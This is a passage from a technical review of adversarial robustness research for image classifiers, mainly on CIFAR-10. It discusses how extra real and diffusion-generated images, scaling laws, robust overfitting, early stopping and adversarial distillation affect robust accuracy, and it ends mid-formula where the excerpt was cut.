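Data from a less similar distribution can still help if it shows which features matter. Suppose the classes differ in only m of the d coordinates, and the same m coordinates separate the extra data. Deng and colleagues use the unlabelled inputs to find these coordinates and discard the others. The number of labelled examples needed for robustness then grows with √m instead of √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 10,000 of a million coordinates matter, this reduces the number tenfold.

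They also tested whether real images help when collected with little care. Within hours, they downloaded 500,000 pictures by typing words related to the CIFAR-10 classes into an image search engine. A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the expected class to only 68% of these pictures. Adding them to the training data still gave a robust accuracy of 58.8%. This was 3.4 points above TRADES, about half the gain that Carmon and colleagues got from their filtered pictures. On SVHN, the benefit shrank as Deng and colleagues added more random noise to the extra images.

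### When more data makes a robust classifier worse

In all of these experiments, a suitable set of extra images improved robust accuracy. On unaltered inputs, however, more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers, as Chen and colleagues found. It can also make the robust classifier itself perform worse on those inputs when the adversary is strong relative to the differences between the classes, as Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*.

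A small example from Min and colleagues shows how this happens. The inputs lie in ten columns. Each column has a point of class +1 at height μ and a point of class −1 at height −μ, and all 20 points are equally likely. The classifier sets a boundary in each column and labels points above it +1. For each column, robust training chooses the boundary with the fewest robust errors on the training set. If several boundaries tie, it chooses the one closest to zero.

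With no training examples, every boundary is at zero and the classifier labels all unaltered points correctly. In the weak-adversary regime, where ε is below 2μ, it continues to do so however many examples it gets.

Now let ε exceed 2μ, so that the adversary can push a point of class +1 below the position of its −1 counterpart. If the training set contains a +1 point from some column, robust training has to lower the boundary there to μ − ε, which is below −μ. The −1 point in that column is now on the wrong side even when nobody alters it. Adding that point to the training set does not help, because no boundary can protect both. Every column with training data therefore has a standard error of one half, and with n examples the expected standard error is

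½·( 1 − 0.9ⁿ )

As the training set grows, the robustly trained classifier's error on unperturbed inputs rises from 5% with one example to 33% with ten and almost 50% with fifty. Its robust error falls from 95% to 67% to about 50%, the lowest value any classifier can reach at this ε.

Min and colleagues also describe a middle regime in the Gaussian model, with ε slightly below the class mean, in which the loss on unaltered inputs falls, rises and falls again as n grows. Their proof appears to contain an error. For one coordinate with weight w and average training value u, robust training maximises u·w − ε·|w|. If u lies between 0 and ε, the best weight is zero, but the formula in the proof gives the largest negative weight. After correcting the weight to zero in that case, the loss falls steadily whenever ε is below the mean. Their simulations of a different classifier, which uses a single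 threshold and is scored by its number of mistakes, show a rise followed by a fall, so the middle regime may exist elsewhere.

Photographs would be in the strong regime only if perturbations were comparable to the differences between classes, and the distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the usual ε is too small for that. The 500,000 extra pictures also narrowed the gap that Chen and colleagues studied. An ordinary network's advantage over the robust one in accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 11 points to about 7. Some of the remaining gap may be permanent, as it can be in the Gaussian model.

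### Models trained on billions of images

Half a million images is a small training set by current standards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often altering an image made a model misclassify it after labelling the original correctly. The results were averaged over six kinds of alteration, including random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and similar corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects.

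Tenfold more training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, tenfold more data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, and tenfold more parameters with a drop of 12.5. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the failure rate by about two points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of altered pictures. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not beat it.

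These figures are weak evidence about robust error as defined for CIFAR-10. The alterations were often clearly visible and had no size limit, and the procedure that made them did not use the model's gradients or search for the worst change to each picture. A model could therefore do well on all six tests and still fail against a projected gradient attack at ε = 8/255. The network that Carmon and colleagues trained on 550,000 images without an adversary failed against that attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the 36 models differ in architecture, training method and image quality.

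## Whether generated examples close the gap

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the 500,000 extra photographs, later withdrew the collection because some of the pictures were offensive. Since 2021 researchers have mostly used generated images instead, which have helped raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 57% to 75%. The generators behind the main early results learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so they added no new observations of the world. If that dataset is too small for robustness, it is puzzling that images generated from it help so much.

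### From one million to 300 million pictures

Diffusion models have been the most useful generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to photographs. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) first train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 images. The classifier pseudo-labels each generated image. They then run adversarial training on a mixture of generated and original images.

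Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried this with one million images generated by DDPM, an early diffusion model. They used a WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 267 million parameters. Its robust accuracy rose from about 57% to 63.58%, and to 64.20% when they also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. They checked with DDPM's developers that it had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

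Later results used more pictures, better generators or larger networks:

| Source | Generator | Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, starting point | none | none | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | DDPM | 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | DDPM | 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
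| *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, 2021 | DDPM | 10 million | ResNeSt-152 | 62.79% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | EDM | 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024 | EDM, PFGM++ and DG | 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

EDM is a newer diffusion model, PFGM++ is a closely related kind of generator, and DG adds a second network that steers a diffusion model towards more realistic pictures.

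In 2021, real photographs still improved robust accuracy more per image than generated ones did. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the WideResNet-70-16 with the 500,000 web photographs and got 65.88%. One million DDPM images without CutMix gave about three quarters of the gain from those photographs, and 100 million gave a slightly larger gain than the photographs did.

Model size and training time also change from row to row. With 100 million DDPM pictures, Gowal and colleagues reached 58.50% robust accuracy with a small ResNet-18, 63.38% with a 36-million-parameter WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with the WideResNet-70-16, so model size matters even when pictures are plentiful. Models given larger sets also trained for longer. For a WideResNet-28-10 with one million EDM pictures, doubling the training time raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. With 20 million pictures and triple that doubled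 training time, it reached 67.31%.

### The highest score so far

In April 2026 the RobustBench leaderboard ranked the 73.71% network first. The top model in Bunzel's comparison scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the same as a leaderboard entry called MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the 73.71% network after training. An attack that approximates the gradient of the filtering step lowers MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

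Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others. Their larger model, ViT-L/2, reaches 74.97% accuracy against AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. The gap between the two accuracies is 21 points, down from 28 for the 57.14% network trained without generated images.

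Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of the 73.71% network and reported 76.4%. That score is not comparable with the others because the new layer's prediction for one image depends on the other images in the same batch. The score also comes from an attack procedure designed for this defence, under which the original network scored 74.1%. The best result under the standard test is therefore ViT-L/2's 74.97%.

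Wu and colleagues used the EDM pictures released in 2023 rather than generating their own. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% with these pictures. The last 3.7 points came from a larger network and five times as many training passes. Judging by the training speeds they report, this took about 16 times as long on the same hardware, so the gain at this stage came from more computation, without any new pictures, real or generated.

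### What a generator can add

A generator and the classifier trained on its generated images can be treated as a single learner that turns 50,000 labelled images into a classifier. Any information-theoretic lower bound for 50,000 labelled images therefore applies to this learner, however many images it generates.

In the earlier Gaussian example with a million coordinates, averaging ten labelled examples gives a classifier with a robust error of 58%. Suppose a generator estimates the class means from those ten examples and produces new examples around its estimates. If the learner averages only ten generated examples, it adds as much noise as the estimates already contained, so its robust error is 99.99%, the same as with five real examples. Averaging more generated examples reduces the added noise. In the limit of infinitely many, the learner recovers the generator's estimates, which give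 a robust error of 58%.

Now suppose the generator has built into it the fact that the coordinates come in blocks of 100 equal values, so that one real example is enough, as before. A learner that doesn't use the block structure and only averages 1,000 generated examples produces a classifier that withstands the attack with a margin of about 20 standard deviations. The generated examples pass the block structure on to the classifier. Prior information again gets around the lower bound, but here it is built into the generator instead of the classifier.

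Diffusion models plausibly encode such knowledge about photographs. Their networks treat neighbouring pixels as related, and training them to remove noise favours features that survive small disturbances. But this explanation holds only if no outside photographs influenced the generated examples, and the evidence on that varies.

DDPM's developers confirmed that their CIFAR-10 model was trained without additional real data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) states that the 2023 recipe also used no additional real data to train its diffusion models, and ViT-L/2 uses the same generated images. RobustBench lists the 73.71% network as trained without extra data.

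Results on other datasets are harder to interpret. Gowal and colleagues trained separate generators on the training sets of SVHN and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Robust accuracy rose from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN and reached 33.49% on CIFAR-100, about 3.5 points above the previous best without extra data. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 26.66%, but that generator was trained on ImageNet, so the gain may come from real photographs outside the TinyImageNet training set.

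A little outside knowledge could also enter the CIFAR-10 results through the choice of generator design. Researchers compare generators by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, with lower values being better. These statistics come from a network trained on ImageNet, so choosing a design by its FID uses some information from beyond the 50,000 training images. This is unlikely to account for much of an 18-point gain.

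### Comparing generators

If generated images helped only by adding training data, the choice of generator would not matter much. Gowal and colleagues compared five generators, each fitted only to the CIFAR-10 training set. They drew one million images from each and trained a WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 54.44% without generated images.

The crudest generator fits one Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class. Its pictures are coloured blurs. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real pictures from generated ones. For a sample of pictures from each source, the comparison also recorded whether the most similar other picture was a training image, a test image or another picture from the same generator:

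| Generator | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another generated picture | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.6 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.2 | 60.73% |

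The gains range from 0.9 to 6.3 points across the five generators, even though all five started from the same photographs and supplied the same number of pictures. The generator's assumptions evidently matter a great deal.

A generator that copied its training images would produce images much closer to them than to held-out test images. DDPM's images are as close to the test images as to the training images. By contrast, when Gowal and colleagues blended pairs of training images, 90% of the blends were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. They caution that this comparison measures similarity only roughly.

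Even the blurred Gaussian images improved robust accuracy, but only when original images made up between half and nine tenths of each batch. The 0.93-point gain is the best result among the several proportions tested. Ten repeated runs without generated images varied by about 0.4 points, so the gain is probably real but small. Training on one million DDPM images alone gave a more robust network than training on the 50,000 original images.

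Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern with a better generator. A ViT-B/2 trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs had a robust accuracy of 56.9% against a 40-step projected gradient attack, while one trained only on generated pictures reached 73.6%. Making photographs a tenth of the mix raised this only to 73.8%, so training the classifier on the photographs added little once the generator had learned from them.

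### When generated pictures are enough

To explain these results, Gowal and colleagues gave conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels must label every realistic image correctly. If the robust classifier being trained has limited size, the generator must also match the true distribution exactly.

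With unlimited model size and computation, a much weaker requirement than an exact match is enough. The generator must have some chance of producing pictures in every region that realistic images occupy, and it must never produce a picture that an adversary could have used to fool the classifier that labels the pictures. Bad pictures can therefore help in principle, because even a generator of coloured blurs has some chance of covering every region.

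These conditions do not contradict the Gaussian lower bound, because they exclude the difficulty behind it. They require that two realistic inputs with different labels never lie within ε of each other. In the Gaussian model, any point can come from either class, so no classifier satisfies the conditions. They also assume that an ordinary classifier without errors is already available. Making that classifier's answers stable is then the only remaining task, and it needs no further labels.

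In practice, the classifier that labels the generated images can be fairly inaccurate. Gowal and colleagues replaced the usual one, which was right on 95.68% of test images, with one that was right on only 74.47%. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with one million DDPM images still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated images.

A further experiment comes close to testing the data explanation directly. Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the true distribution, so they could generate as many training examples from it as they wanted, and tested classifiers on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. When all the added training images came from BigGAN, networks of every size reduced their robust error to nearly zero. When 99% were Gaussian blurs and 1% came from BigGAN, the WideResNet-70-16 did 17 points better than the ResNet-18.

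Ordinary adversarial training can produce a small, highly robust classifier for at least one distribution of image-like inputs, given enough examples. This counts against the idea that adversarial training must fail on images for computational reasons. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because BigGAN's images are less varied. Most of them resemble other BigGAN images more than they resemble any real image.

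### Passing on the generator's features

If the gain comes from what the generator has learned, it should be possible to transfer some of it without generating images. Huang and colleagues did this using the internal features that a diffusion model computes while it removes noise. During adversarial training, they rewarded the classifier when its features on attacked images resembled the diffusion model's features on the same images with a little random noise added.

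Using the features raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% without any generated images. The gain was smaller when the training set included generated images: 0.7 points with one million, 0.6 with 20 million, and 0.7 for a ViT-B/2 with 50 million, which reached 72.03%. The features and the images seem to provide some of the same information.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether exposure to noisy images alone explained the benefit. They trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of restoring them and used its features as the target. With one million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without such a target. The diffusion model must therefore have learned something useful from restoring whole images that it would not have learned from classifying them.

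They doubt, however, that generated pictures help mainly because of their realism, and cite earlier evidence that such pictures are easier to classify than real photographs. The table of generators partly supports this doubt, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but gives less robustness.

### Whether 50,000 images are too few

Together, these results refute the version of the data explanation in which the size of CIFAR-10 limits robust accuracy to about 57%. That was the best result from its 50,000 images alone at the start of 2021, but Rebuffi and colleagues raised it to 60.07% with CutMix and no generated images. Learners that start from the same images and also use a generator now reach more than 70%, so the images contain enough information for a learner with suitable assumptions to reach that accuracy.

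Results with generated examples do not contradict the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, because the theorem concerns learners that must work for most possible mean vectors, whereas a diffusion model only has to work for the distribution of photographs.

The evidence strengthens another version of the data explanation, in which adversarial training, as engineers practise it, needs far more than 50,000 different inputs. The generator supplies them without further photographs. The problem therefore came largely from the training procedure rather than the dataset, though the remaining robust error may have a different cause. More real photographs might still help, if only because they could be used to train a better generator.

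### A scaling law for robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tried to work out how far this approach can go. Its formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of network parameters P, the number of generated training images G and their FID, F:

loss = A / Pᵃ + B·(1 + F)ˢ / Gᵇ + E·(1 + F)ᵗ

A, B, E and the four exponents are constants estimated from experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third term depends on image quality and remains however large both become, so a flawed generator leaves some loss that generating more images cannot remove.

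The paper estimated most of the constants from 40 training runs, one for each combination of eight WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters and five dataset sizes from 5 to 100 million pictures. It estimated the quality exponents from runs on three lower-quality sets of pictures. The formula then predicted the losses well for two further sets that were not used in the fitting.

The estimated floor on the loss is 0.56 for PFGM++, whose images have an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a perfect generator. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching the paper's estimate of human accuracy, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

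The 73.71% network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate is nearly a billion times as much. Under the law, with high-quality pictures, model size and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate, so each would be some 30,000 times as large. With lower-quality pictures, at an FID of 35.5, most additional computation should go into a larger network, because more of the same pictures add little.

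Within the range of the experiments, the law was useful. It implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record network's 70.69%. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7%.

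The long-range predictions are much less certain. They extend the curve by nine orders of magnitude in computation and to better image quality than any generator in the study achieved. A second version of the formula also fits the data well, but it gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images.

All the runs also used WideResNets and essentially one training method. ViT-L/2 has about as many parameters as the largest WideResNets and was trained for the equivalent of 10,000 passes over CIFAR-10. That is 500 million images, counting repeats, the same as for the 73.71% network. It scored 1.3 points higher with only 50 million distinct generated images instead of 300 million. Changing the architecture can evidently shift the curve, so the 10³⁰ figure applies to WideResNets trained with this method.

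### Attacked images that people misread

A plateau at 90% would make sense if the attack sometimes changed what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* investigated this using the 2,629 test images that the 73.71% network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then labelled the originals.

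Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would have been right about all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The study counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like a different animal. In the rest, the original object was no longer recognisable.

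The paper bases its statement that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels on the average human error of 9.5%, but the 727 invalid images are only 7.3% of the test set. People also misread some of the original CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 × 32 pixels. Judging by the drop in accuracy, about a third of the human errors would have occurred without any attack.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They saw the attacked version of each image before the original, which may have helped them recognise the original. Assuming they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images makes human accuracy look too high. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so the results do not measure how robust human vision is. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

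The human estimate agrees with the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, and human mistakes don't prove that a classifier must fail on the same images. Under the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, an error is unavoidable only when the adversary can turn images of two different classes into the same picture. If the adversary can make a horse look like a deer, but can't turn any real photograph of a deer into that same picture, a classifier could still call it a horse and count as robust. It would then disagree with what people see, which is not what people want from a robust classifier.

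The study therefore proposes excluding invalid images from the benchmark and developing attacks that leave the correct label recognisable. It also calls for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, because scaling alone would take too much compute. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people is 96.46%. The remaining 1,902 failures, 19% of the original test set, are attacked images that at least one of the three people still recognised.

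## What changes to the training algorithm have gained

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has risen from 44% in 2018 to about 60% for models trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images without extra real or generated data. Stopping training at the right time can account for roughly half of that rise. The rest came from changes to the loss, the weight updates, the labels and the network, nearly all of it by 2022.

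### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test error throughout training. The algorithm makes large changes to the weights at first and smaller ones after 100 passes over the data. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after that switch. By the end of the run it had risen to 51.4%, although robust training error was still falling, an effect called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks rarely behave like this, and developers usually train them for as long as is practical.

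Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets:

| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping means saving the network as it was after the epoch (pass over the data) with the lowest robust error. To find that epoch without using test images, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images. For a PreActResNet-18, a small 18-layer network, choosing the epoch with these images gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose it using the test set.

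Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms. The reported robust error of TRADES was 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training, but that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

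That comparison used projected gradient attacks, but TRADES has a small advantage under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran both methods three times in *Robust Alignment* and kept the most robust epoch of each run. TRADES raised average robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% on a ResNet-18 and from 51.0% to 51.9% on a WideResNet-28-10, but lowered standard accuracy by two to three points.

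Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, masking part of each picture and blending pairs of pictures. At the end of training, none of these did as well as early stopping. Combining them with early stopping gained at most half a percentage point. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Reducing the step size more gradually did not prevent overfitting either. Only adding the 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs of Carmon and colleagues gave a clear improvement, lowering the error at the best epoch to 40.2%.

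More training images can also prevent robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), networks trained without generated images performed best after fewer than 90 of 400 epochs. With 20 million generated images, networks performed best at the end of training, and early stopping made little difference.

### Later changes to training

Since 2020, many methods have tried to prevent robust overfitting rather than stop training before it begins. One of them, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the pixels and also, before each update, moves the network's weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Training therefore favours weights that keep the robust loss low even when they change slightly.

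Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights and uses the averaged network for predictions. With the common decay rate of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. RobustBench lists one network at 62.54% with averaging and 61.56% without it. Averaging also affected whether data augmentation helped. CutMix, which Rebuffi and colleagues used to reach 60.07% without added images, helped when they combined it with weight averaging.

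Other methods change the labels. A method called LTD replaces labels such as "100% cat" with softened predictions from an ordinarily trained network. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest why such labels might help. Once a network recognises cats by one feature, learning a second can at first raise robust training error, because the new feature is still easy to attack. The network may then never learn the second feature through adversarial training. Zhou and Pei derive this from a simplified model of the data, with assumed values for how vulnerable each feature is.

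Researchers have also replaced ReLU, an activation function that has a sharp corner at zero, with smooth functions such as SiLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) combined SiLU with weight averaging and a larger network and reached 57.14%. The leaderboard entry does not show how much each change contributed.

### Comparing like with like

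The next table pairs results that differ in as few respects as possible. All are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack or a stronger evaluation. ε is 8/255, except for TRADES, where it is 0.031, which is almost the same. Most of the results come from RobustBench. The two algorithm rows for 2026 come from Wang and colleagues and from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues added a small module that rescales a network's internal signals.

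| Source of gain | Change | Held fixed | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Plain adversarial training (2018) to TRADES with early stopping (2019) | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04% to 53.08% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm | TRADES to adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 53.08% to 56.17% | 3.1 |
| Algorithm | Weight perturbation to the best later method (2022) | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 56.17% to 58.04% | 1.9 |
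| Algorithm | Weight averaging to Robust Alignment (2026) | PreActResNet-18, no added images | 49.89% to 51.65% | 1.8 |
| Algorithm and architecture | Rescaling module and its losses (2026) | ResNet-18, no added images | 44.28% to 47.28% | 3.0 |
| Algorithm | Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | WideResNet-28-10, extra photographs | 59.53% to 60.04% | 0.5 |
| Algorithm | New loss function (2024) | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% to 67.73% | 0.4 |
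| Architecture | ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 (2022) | Same method, no added images | 52.48% to 57.81% | 5.3 |
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-10 to twice the width (2024) | Same method, no added images | 57.30% to 58.09% | 0.8 |
| Architecture | Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million generated images | 70.69% to 71.07% | 0.4 |
| Real data | Extra photographs (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% to 65.87% | 8.7 |
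| Generated data | 100 million DDPM images (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% to 66.10% | 9.0 |
| Generated data | DDPM to EDM images (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% to 67.31% | 3.9 |

In several rows, the gain still has more than one possible cause. The first row combines a new loss with early stopping. Rice and colleagues gained 8.2 points from early stopping alone, so the loss probably contributed little. Different teams produced many of the pairs, so details such as training length and step size may also differ. The runs with generated images also had more training time.

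Even so, the comparison suggests that the benefits of algorithmic improvements and extra data partly overlap. Adversarial weight perturbation gained 3.1 points without added images but only 0.5 with them. This would make sense if the method works mainly by preventing robust overfitting, since a larger training set already reduces it.

For a WideResNet-34-10 trained without added images, the total gain was 14 points by 2022, and RobustBench lists no better result at that size since then. Progress may have stalled less than this suggests, because Bunzel found no post-2024 models on the leaderboard.

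The 2026 papers, however, show little new progress. Wang and colleagues use smaller perturbations for training images near the decision boundary, and add a penalty that encourages the network's predictions to change gradually between altered versions of the same image. Their robust accuracy of 51.65% was the best of the 12 methods they compared on a PreActResNet-18. But *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which their comparison leaves out, has a RobustBench entry of 52.48% for the very similar ResNet-18. Its standard accuracy is also higher, 85.7% compared with 82.8%.

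The measured gain from the rescaling module depends heavily on the attack. The module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under a 20-step projected gradient attack, but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Two older modules that Gonçalves and colleagues tested raised accuracy under the projected gradient attack and lowered it under AutoAttack. The rescaled network's 47.28% is still below the 49.89% that plain adversarial training with weight averaging reaches on a similar network.

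*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a much higher score, 76.63%, for a network trained without adversarial examples. That network's output is partly random, so the evaluation uses a different version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs. The score is therefore not comparable with those in the table.

### Why adversarial training memorises

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why an adversarially trained network can do well on new unaltered pictures and on attacked training pictures, yet fail on new pictures under attack. They begin with a simple classifier that behaves this way. If an input lies within ε of a training example, the classifier outputs that example's label. Otherwise it gives the answer of an ordinary, vulnerable classifier.

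As long as the classes are more than 2ε apart, this rule never assigns two labels to the same input. It makes no robust errors on the training set. On new inputs, it is as accurate as the ordinary classifier and about as easy to attack. Li and Li prove that a network can implement the rule with about n·d more parameters than the ordinary classifier, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas robustness on new inputs can require exponentially many.

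This makes memorisation the less demanding solution, but does not show that training finds it. Li and Li therefore follow the training of a small convolutional network on artificial inputs made of several patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the label, and the others contain random noise. During training, the adversary can change only the patch with the pattern, but can weaken the pattern almost to nothing.

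The network first learns the pattern well enough to classify unaltered inputs. Its progress then nearly stops, because so little of the pattern survives the attack that learning it better barely reduces the loss. The noise, which the training attack does not alter, is now more useful, so the network memorises it in each training example. Li and Li prove that the network ends with almost no standard error or robust training error, but a robust test error of at least about one half. The number of steps before memorisation takes hold grows in proportion to n, which fits the finding that more images delay or prevent robust overfitting.

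Their simulation reached 98.5% standard accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. It is a weak check of the theorem because the theorem assumes that a little of the pattern always remains, while the simulation's settings let the adversary erase it completely. Under those settings, no classifier could have had an expected robust accuracy above 50% on new inputs.

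In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace memorisation to particular images. In adversarial distillation, a "student" network learns, while under attack, to reproduce the predictions of a robust "teacher", usually a larger network. A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student.

Lee and Chung trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, ten with each of six methods, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18s failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images are not simply mislabelled or unreadable.

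In their theoretical model, some training inputs contain a pattern that the student cannot represent. Without such inputs, adversarial training succeeds, because the updates fade once the student has learned the patterns it can represent. Even a few unlearnable inputs keep the updates going. The student can fit these inputs only by memorising their noise, which an adversary can then exploit to fool it on new inputs. A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable inputs also pushes the student to memorise. If the teacher instead gives both classes equal probability on those inputs, the student is no longer pushed to memorise and stays robust.

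Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 with five distillation methods and two teachers. One teacher was the network with 66.10% robust accuracy, which was trained with 100 million generated images and was very confident on the unlearnable images. The other had 57.71% robust accuracy, was trained with LTD on CIFAR-10 alone, and was highly uncertain about those images. At the end of training, the more robust teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the less robust teacher's students averaged 50.6%.

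Robust overfitting explains only part of this difference. The first group had lost 7.2 points since their best epoch, and the second group had lost 0.5. Adding these losses back to the groups' scores under a projected gradient attack reduces the difference from 12.5 points to about six. The teachers also differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence. But across a larger collection of public networks, teachers that were less certain about the unlearnable images also produced more robust students.

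Preventing robust overfitting does not necessarily close the robust generalisation gap. The students of the uncertain teacher hardly overfitted, but their robust accuracy was still 28 points higher on training images than on test images.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that the hardest images contribute little to robustness. They identified the training images whose classification could be flipped by an attack with a tenth of the usual ε. Shrinking the perturbations on those images left the network's robustness almost unchanged and could improve its standard accuracy, while shrinking them on all the other images made the network much less robust.

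Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a training loss that also allows for sampling error. Their adversary can alter the images and then, within a budget γ, change how often each kind of image occurs. With high probability, the average adversarial loss on new examples is no higher than this training loss, provided that γ exceeds

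m·log(4/δ) / n

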